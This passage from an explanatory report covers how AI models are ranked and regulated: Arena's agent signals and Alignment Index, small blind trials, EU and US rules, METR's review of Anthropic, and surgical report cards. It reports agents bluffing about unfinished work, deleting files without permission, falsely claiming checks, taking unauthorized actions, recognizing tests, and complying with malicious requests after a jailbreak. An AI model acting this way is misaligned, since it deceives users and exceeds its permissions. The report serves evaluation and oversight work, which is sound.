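where *Ȳ<sub>m</sub>* is the average result with model *m* and *M* is the number of models. If three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the average is 60% and their scores are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model joins and succeeds in 80% of tasks, the average rises to 65%, and the first model's score falls to +5 although it works as well as before. The original three keep their order, since they all lose the same five points.

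According to Arena (2026), the system may switch to another model if a reply seems likely to fail and break the session. The random assignment stays fair only if Arena still counts that session against the first model. If Arena dropped such sessions or credited them to the replacement, unreliable models would look better than they are.

#### Approval and observed failure

The ranking began with five signals and now has four, which Arena weights equally. Three depend on how users react, and the fourth counts errors in running Bash commands, which are typed instructions to a computer.

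| Signal | What raises the score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on a task approves it | User approval |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User approval |
| Steerability | Replies need few corrections, and the user accepts the fixes | User approval |
| Bash reliability | Few commands fail through the agent's own mistakes | Observed failure |

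Approval therefore makes up three-quarters of the score, the same share that votes have in Arena's factuality leaderboard. In June, observed failures made up a larger share, two of the five signals, because Arena also penalized agents for calling tools that didn't exist.

Approval is better evidence of quality here than in a quick vote, because a person who asked for a website can open it and click the buttons, and may spend hours with the agent before judging it. But users can still easily miss a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet. Arena also describes what it calls bluffing, where an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete. If users don't notice, they approve the unfinished work.

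The scores also depend on definitions that Arena has had to change. Until 30 September, steerability measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user complained, so a model could score higher despite making more mistakes. One that made 40 mistakes in 100 replies and fixed 32 would have scored 80%, while one that made 10 and fixed 5 would have scored 50%. The new version counts replies that needed no correction.

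The Bash signal had a similar flaw. It measured only how quickly a model recovered from an error, so avoiding errors earned no credit. It now measures failures per command. An AI judge decides which failures were the agent's fault, because the old rules had flagged some correct tests as errors and missed some real errors. Arena reports that many models changed rank after this revision, so a small lead on one of these signals may depend more on how the signal is defined than on differences between the models.

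#### How the order differs from the vote ranking

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) applies the four signals to programming work. On 22 November it covered about 1.06 million sessions and 69 models. The table compares some of its ranks with those in Arena's main vote-based text ranking from the same day.

| Model | By votes | Coding Index | Task completion in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
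| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | Below 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much computation the model uses. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth by votes but led the Coding Index by 107 points. OpenAI, which had no model in the top 20 by votes a week earlier, had six entries in the Coding Index's top 15, including GPT-6.2 Astra in sixth place. Astra was 174 points behind Fable 5.2, and there was also a wide gap between the two in Epoch's graded work.

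Part of the difference arises because the text ranking covers every kind of question. When Arena counted only votes on software and IT prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon still ranked first, but its lead fell from seven points to one. Writing a short piece of code in a chat is also a different job from building and repairing a program over an hour, and voters may never run the code.

Fable 5.2 has a big lead even though it scored slightly lower than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion (1,338 compared with 1,346). If the index is the plain average of the four signals, Fable 5.2 must average about 1,537 on the other three, compared with about 1,323 for Sonnet 5.5. Those three are praise, steerability and command failures, so users evidently found Fable 5.2 much better to work with, or its commands failed much less often, or both.

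Someone who cares mainly about getting the job done might therefore prefer a cheaper model. The median coding task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2, $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5 and $2.17 with Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures come from whatever tasks people set, and longer tasks cost more with any of the three.

Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.35% above the average model and GPT-6 Astra at 15.15% above it. It lists only models that offer the best results for their price, so a reader who took it for the full ranking would get the order wrong. Scores from before the November revision use a different scale and can't be compared with these.

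#### The Alignment Index

A user who approves a bluff raises an agent's score, so it helps to have a ranking that counts the bluffs. On 8 October, Arena launched its Alignment Index, which looks for three kinds of failure in the records of real sessions:

- The agent did something the user hadn't asked for or allowed.
- It attributed something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- It claimed to have finished a task that was not finished.

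Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even so, leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely reported making checks.

GPT-6.1 Sol ranked only 13th on the Coding Index in November, but a company whose agent will have access to customer records might reasonably choose it over a model its programmers like more.

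If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300. For a failure that happens in 1% of sessions, that gives a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is enough to tell a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2%. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. Two people reading the record could disagree about whether a user who wrote "clean up this folder" had given permission to delete the old drafts.

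Researchers can also stage awkward situations instead of waiting for them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including honesty and manipulation. An AI model scored the results, and the researchers checked its scoring against human judges. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on others, so a poor result on honesty is a reason to be wary of a model's other behavior too.

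### A blind trial on one's own tasks

None of these rankings is based on the reader's own contracts, lesson plans or code. Readers can run a small trial on their own work, which takes perhaps a day with two models and 30 tasks.

1. Collect 30 recent tasks in roughly the proportions in which they come up at work. Include as many as possible with a known correct result. Choose them before seeing any answers.
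2. Write down what would make an answer unacceptable, such as a wrong figure or a missing warning.
3. Give each task to both systems in a new conversation, using the product and settings you would actually buy. Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and the software that runs them, and found that the software could make a big difference to cost even when success rates were similar.
4. Ask a colleague to remove the names, shuffle the order and keep the key.
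5. Mark each answer for errors first. Only then decide which of the two you would rather have.
6. Count the wins, leaving out ties, and then look at the key.

Marking errors before picking a favorite keeps the trial from measuring only which answers the tester likes. An AI model can help mark errors, but not if it is one of the two being tested or closely related to either, because AI judges favor their own answers.

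#### What 20 wins out of 30 means

Two equally good systems would split 30 comparisons 20 to 10, or more unevenly, about 10% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.099), so 20 wins don't clearly show that one system is better. With 21 wins, the probability falls to 4.3%, below the usual 5% limit.

Thirty comparisons are enough to detect a big difference but not a small one. The table shows how often the better system would reach 21 wins, and how many comparisons it would need for an 80% chance of passing the same 5% test.

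| Better system's true share of wins | Chance of at least 21 wins in 30 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | about 190 |
| 70% | 59% | about 47 |
| 80% | 94% | about 20 |

If both systems cost the same, a user who has to pick one should still take the one that won 20. The 5% limit matters more when switching is expensive, for example because 50 people would need retraining.

When tasks have a right answer, only those that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose system A gets 27 of 30 tasks right and system B gets 23. If both were right on 21 tasks and both wrong on one, A alone was right on six and B alone on two. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen 29% of the time, so A's four-task lead is weak evidence that it is better.

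The developers of Ruby on Rails, free software for building websites, run a larger trial of this kind. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 programming tasks three times each. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57. With so few runs, a model that scored 92% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 83% to 97%, and the estimate is even less certain because the runs repeat the same tasks.

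The systems differed more clearly in price. All 63 runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, $120 with Opus 5 and $146 with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, compared with 9.7 for Opus 5. When two systems are about equally accurate, buyers can still use a trial to choose between them on price and speed.

Failed runs can also show what to check in a model's work. In an earlier round, Ruby on Rails (2026) found that only a quarter of Claude Fable 5's failed runs had changed the files that needed fixing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models found the right files in nearly 80% of their failures but fixed them incorrectly. The developers call this a hint because each model failed only a few times. If the pattern holds, someone reviewing Fable 5's work should first check whether it changed the right file, while someone reviewing GPT-5.6's work should check the change itself.

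#### Checking for confident errors

An error does less harm if the system warns the user that its answer might be wrong. Testers can check whether it does this by giving it tasks with known answers, asking how likely each of its answers is to be correct, and comparing the figures for its right and wrong answers.

Calibration alone isn't enough to choose between AI systems. Suppose two systems each get 24 of 30 answers right, and both are perfectly calibrated. The first gives every answer 80% confidence, so a user with time to check ten answers would have to pick them at random and would find about two of the six errors. The second gives 40% confidence to ten answers, four of which are right, and 100% to the other 20, which are all right. Checking the ten doubtful answers would catch all six errors.

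Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that recent models' stated confidence matches their accuracy noticeably better than before. But their ability to distinguish tasks they will solve from tasks they won't has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others.

#### Checking for agreement with false premises

A sycophantic system may accept a mistake in the question. A tester can check for this by asking ten questions that assume something false, such as "Why does our lease give the tenant 60 days' notice?" when the lease says 30. Mixing in ten similar questions with true premises prevents a system that objects to everything from getting a perfect score.

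You can then test how the system handles disagreement by replying to each factual answer that you think it is wrong, without giving a reason. A good system checks its work, corrects a real error and otherwise keeps its answer. A system that always gives way would correct all six errors in the example above but abandon all 24 correct answers, leaving six right out of 30. Arena noticed something similar in agent mode, where agents that objected to a user's request usually sounded firm but rarely stuck to their objections.

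If a system accepts none of the ten false premises, its true rate of accepting them could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 30 tasks without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 10%. A small trial can rule out a system that is often wrong, but measuring a failure that happens once in 200 jobs takes thousands of sessions, or testing by a government or another well-funded body. It is sensible to copy files that matter before letting an agent work on them, however well it did on the 30 tasks.

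## What regulators can measure instead of popularity

Regulators can run tests far too large for a single buyer, but they still have to decide which systems to examine first. User counts help with that decision, because a fault does more damage when more people encounter it.

Suppose one chatbot has 100 million users and gives seriously harmful advice to 1 in 10,000 of them each year. Another has 100,000 users and harms 1 in 100. The popular chatbot is a hundred times safer for each user, yet it harms 10,000 people a year, compared with 1,000 for the other. A regulator with time to inspect only one should start with the popular one. That would also be true if both chatbots harmed 1 user in 100, so the user count measures exposure but not the quality of advice.

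### User thresholds in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under these rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its EU search users at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing risks, paying for independent audits and giving researchers access to data.

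The EU's AI Act also considers the number of users. It has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which *Article 51* presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive too. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

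Companies usually like to advertise a large audience, but these thresholds give them a reason to report a smaller one, because it means fewer duties under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* shows that the services report these figures themselves. The fashion retailer Zalando, which had reported more than 83 million monthly users, argued that only about 31 million should count because the rest of its traffic was for goods it sold itself. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own goods.

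A user threshold can also miss a high-stakes system with few users. Software that helps 20 hospitals set drug doses might have only a few thousand users, and that count would not include the patients who receive the doses.

### Keeping reviews honest

Other laws try to protect popularity signals from fraud. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative. It also bans selling fake followers, and buying them to exaggerate one's influence for commercial gain if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake. Each knowing violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000.

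A UK law that took effect in April 2025 bans fake reviews and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. EU law has explicitly banned fake reviews and endorsements since May 2022. It also bars sites from claiming that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check, and it requires search services to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher rank.

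There is little evidence yet on how much these rules have reduced fraud. Shortly before the EU rules took effect, the Commission and national authorities checked 223 large websites and couldn't confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure their reviews were genuine. Repeating the check on the same sites would show whether practices had improved, although a site can have a good procedure and still publish convincing fakes. The Amazon study by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio gives some reason for optimism, because products' ratings fell after their sellers stopped buying reviews.

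The rules were written with shops and social networks in mind, so it is unclear how far they apply to AI rankings. Someone who bought thousands of votes on Arena would deceive the public much as a buyer of reviews does, but a vote between two unnamed models isn't obviously a consumer review.

Even perfect enforcement of rules against fake reviews would only ensure that reviews are genuine. It would not prevent a patient from sincerely giving five stars to a surgeon who removed a healthy appendix.

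### Financial influencers

Rules on financial advice apply to the advisor directly. In the UK, anyone who promotes an investment in the course of business generally needs authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the approval of an authorized firm. Breaking this rule carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison. In 2024, the FCA charged nine people over an unauthorized currency-trading scheme. The reality-television stars accused of promoting it had a combined 4.5 million Instagram followers. In June 2025, a week of joint action with foreign regulators led to three arrests in the UK, seven cease-and-desist letters and more than 650 requests to remove posts.

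These totals measure how active the FCA was. To find out whether followers benefited, it would need to know how much money they lost before and after it acted, or whether they moved to influencers abroad.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has warned influencers that EU market-abuse law applies to them. People who recommend investments in public must reveal who they are, present the facts fairly and disclose conflicts of interest. Professionals, and people who repeatedly recommend investments while presenting themselves as experts, must also make available a list of all their recommendations from the past 12 months, with the dates and the prices at the time.

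A list of twelve months of tips is usually too short to distinguish skill from luck, but it would at least show a follower the losing tips next to the winning ones.

In May 2025, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members are the world's securities regulators, published good practices for dealing with financial influencers. One suggestion is that firms should check and monitor the influencers they hire. This puts some of the responsibility on a company that the regulator already supervises and can find more easily than an anonymous account. The organization can't compel its members to adopt the practices.

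### Telling customers how many lose

European regulators have gone further with contracts for difference, which are bets on whether the price of something will rise or fall, usually made with borrowed money. Since August 2018, brokers have had to state in their advertising what percentage of their retail customers' accounts lost money over the past 12 months, and they must update the figure every three months. Studies by national regulators had found that 74% to 89% of accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per customer.

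This warning corrects the impression left by a trader who posts only winning bets. It also gives the newcomer a baseline, the most useful thing missing from a follower count. But it can be misleading as a way to compare brokers, because it leaves out the size of the losses:

| | Accounts that lose | Accounts that gain | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | 80%, losing €100 each | 20%, gaining €100 each | −€60 |
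| Broker B | 60%, losing €2,000 each | 40%, gaining €500 each | −€1,000 |

Broker B has the more reassuring warning but much worse results. The difference in results may also come from the customers, if B attracts people who take bigger risks.

It is hard to tell how much the warning helps, because ESMA limited borrowing at the same time. The evidence for limits on borrowing is better. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Rawley Heimer and Alp Simsek, 2019) studied a US cap on borrowing for currency trades by comparing US traders with European traders, whom the cap didn't affect. The cap reduced trading by 23% and cut losses by 40% among the traders who had borrowed the most. Regulators may therefore prevent more losses by restricting a product than by describing it accurately.

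### What governments ask of AI developers

Nobody can calculate a loss rate for a chatbot in the same way, because most users never learn whether its answers were right. Regulators have turned to tests, incident reports and audits instead.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers one voluntary way to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect those duties. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign the code's safety chapter promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. They must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator.

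#### Test conditions

The developer's report must explain how it tested the model and include random samples of the inputs and outputs, because the same model can get very different scores on the same task depending on the test method. For example, a model that succeeds in 40% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A developer could truthfully report either number. The 40% figure is a better guide to whether customers can rely on the model, but regulators would learn more from the 92% figure about whether a criminal willing to keep trying could use it.

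Scores also depend on what tools the model had, how long it could work and whether its safety filters were on. Without that information, outsiders can't repeat the test or compare two developers' results.

#### Incident reports

Signatories must also report serious incidents involving their models. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | First report due within |
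|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

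Regulators should compare incidents per million sessions rather than total incidents, because a popular model will be involved in more incidents than an obscure one even if it is safer. A developer that looks hard for problems will also report more of them than one that doesn't, so regulators who punish high counts without checking how each company searches will encourage companies to search less.

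#### Government testing

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models that developers share under voluntary agreements, according to Carrier Management. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in 2026 the institute found AI agents taking unauthorized actions in its tests. Preference votes are not designed to detect this kind of failure.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also relied on voluntary agreements with developers, but it can test models whose files are public without their cooperation. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The evaluation measured how often models comply with malicious requests, which download figures don't show. When the testers used a common trick to get around safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model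 complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center belongs to a government that competes with China, which is a reason for other testers to repeat the work.

#### Audits

An audit checks whether a company does what it says it does. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. This creates the same conflict of interest as issuer-paid bond ratings, and the law has rules to limit it. Auditors can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year, can't charge fees that depend on the result, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company still chooses the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose business. A regulator could remove that pressure by assigning auditors and charging companies a standard fee.

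### What one outside review added

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The wording can matter a lot because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for the size of the speed-up.

METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, could read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

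"Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader might imagine 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate after eleven weeks of work, about fifteen interviews and a study of internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

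The investigation also shows why measuring results is better than asking people for their impressions. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. They may have been right about particular tasks, but a person who writes code much faster can still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Anyone who took the poll as a measure of Anthropic's progress would have overestimated that progress about sixfold.

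#### What redaction takes away

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast, but a company that wanted to protect its profits would also say this.

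The remaining evidence is consistent with very different conclusions. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence the public can't see, so readers have to trust its judgment, a situation METR itself considers far from ideal.

METR did keep some protections. It controlled its methods and conclusions, could say where redactions mattered, and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so Anthropic couldn't quietly remove an unwelcome finding.

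The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. But the review drew only on the company's internal report, so it had far less confidential information to reveal. When METR had more access, it learned more but could publish a smaller share of what it learned.

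METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, so it is closer to strictly independent than most evaluators. But it still depends on the company for access. Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the investigation, and no law requires it to invite METR back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should demand to see the full report. A regulator with a legal right to the complete evidence could check METR's conclusions without publishing anything that would help Anthropic's competitors.

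### When surgeons were graded on deaths

Measuring outcomes can also do harm, because people change their behavior when they are measured. The best-known case began around 1990, when New York started publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, as Pennsylvania later did.

Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% in three years. But William Ghali and colleagues (1997) found that deaths fell about as fast in Massachusetts, which published no such figures.

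Surgeons can lower their published death rates by operating better or by refusing the patients most likely to die. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them.

In *Is More Information Better?*, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) measured the overall effect of publishing surgical death rates. They used national records of elderly patients to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states, before and after publication. They had to include all heart attack patients, even those who had no surgery, because a patient whom every surgeon refuses never appears in the surgical death rate.

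Dranove and colleagues found that after the report cards were published, surgeons operated on healthier patients. Severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which was probably good for them. But on balance, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

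Later research is more favorable. Jonathan Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, found that learning how they compared with their colleagues improved Pennsylvania surgeons' performance about four times as much as the prospect of attracting more patients did. Patients seem to have played a small part. In another survey by Schneider and Epstein, only 12% of bypass patients had known about Pennsylvania's report before their operation. Regulators might therefore get some of the benefit by showing surgeons the figures privately.

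#### Adjusting for difficulty

New York had tried to protect surgeons who took hard cases. It estimated how many of a surgeon's patients would be expected to die, given their age and illnesses, and then calculated

$$\text{adjusted death rate}=\frac{\text{actual deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}}\times\text{state average}$$

Suppose the state average death rate is 3% and two surgeons each operate on 200 patients. The first has frail patients, with 10 expected deaths and 8 actual deaths. The second has healthier patients, with 2 expected deaths and 3 actual deaths. The first has the higher raw death rate (4% compared with 1.5%) but the lower adjusted rate (2.4% compared with 4.5%). The second surgeon may still be good, since an average surgeon with these patients would lose three or more about a third of the time.

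The formula can adjust only for what is in the records. Suppose it gives a patient a 5% risk of dying in surgery, but the surgeon notices something that raises the risk to 15%. Without the operation, the patient's risk is 30%. Surgery would halve the risk, but operating on such patients would, on average, add three times as many deaths to the surgeon's record as the formula predicts, so the surgeon can protect that record by refusing to operate.

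Surgeons or hospitals can also change the records. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld (1995) found that the share of New York's bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to 17% in two years. More careful reporting probably explains some of the increase, but every added illness raises the expected number of deaths and makes the surgeon look better.

AI developers can also avoid hard cases, by training a model to refuse difficult questions. Suppose two models get the same 1,000 questions. One answers 600 and gets 5% of those wrong, and the other answers 950 and gets 8% wrong. The first has the lower error rate but gives 570 correct answers, compared with 874 from the second. Regulators can follow Dranove and colleagues in counting everyone who needed help, by publishing refusals and errors together.

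#### Tests that developers cannot prepare for

A regulator can also keep its questions secret so that developers can't train on the answers. But outsiders then can't spot the faulty questions that many benchmarks contain. Publishing each set after its last use would let them check old results. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer receives every question, so the regulator also needs a way to prevent it from keeping them.

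Hidden questions don't help if the system can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of official emissions tests and turned their pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Language models may recognize tests without being programmed to, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. Random samples from real use, with private details removed, are harder for a model to recognize as tests because they come from its ordinary work.

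Regulators can also change the measures each year. Suppose a good result on one measure is worth $10 million to a developer, and faking it costs $4 million. If the regulator always publishes that measure, faking it pays. If the regulator has ten measures and publishes three at random, the expected reward falls to $3 million, and faking it no longer pays. If a model improves on all ten, the improvement will show up whichever three the regulator picks.

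Rotating measures makes it harder to tell whether models are improving, so the regulator would need to keep some the same. Rotation also works only if the regulator has plenty of good measures, because adding bad ones to keep developers guessing would reward luck rather than quality.
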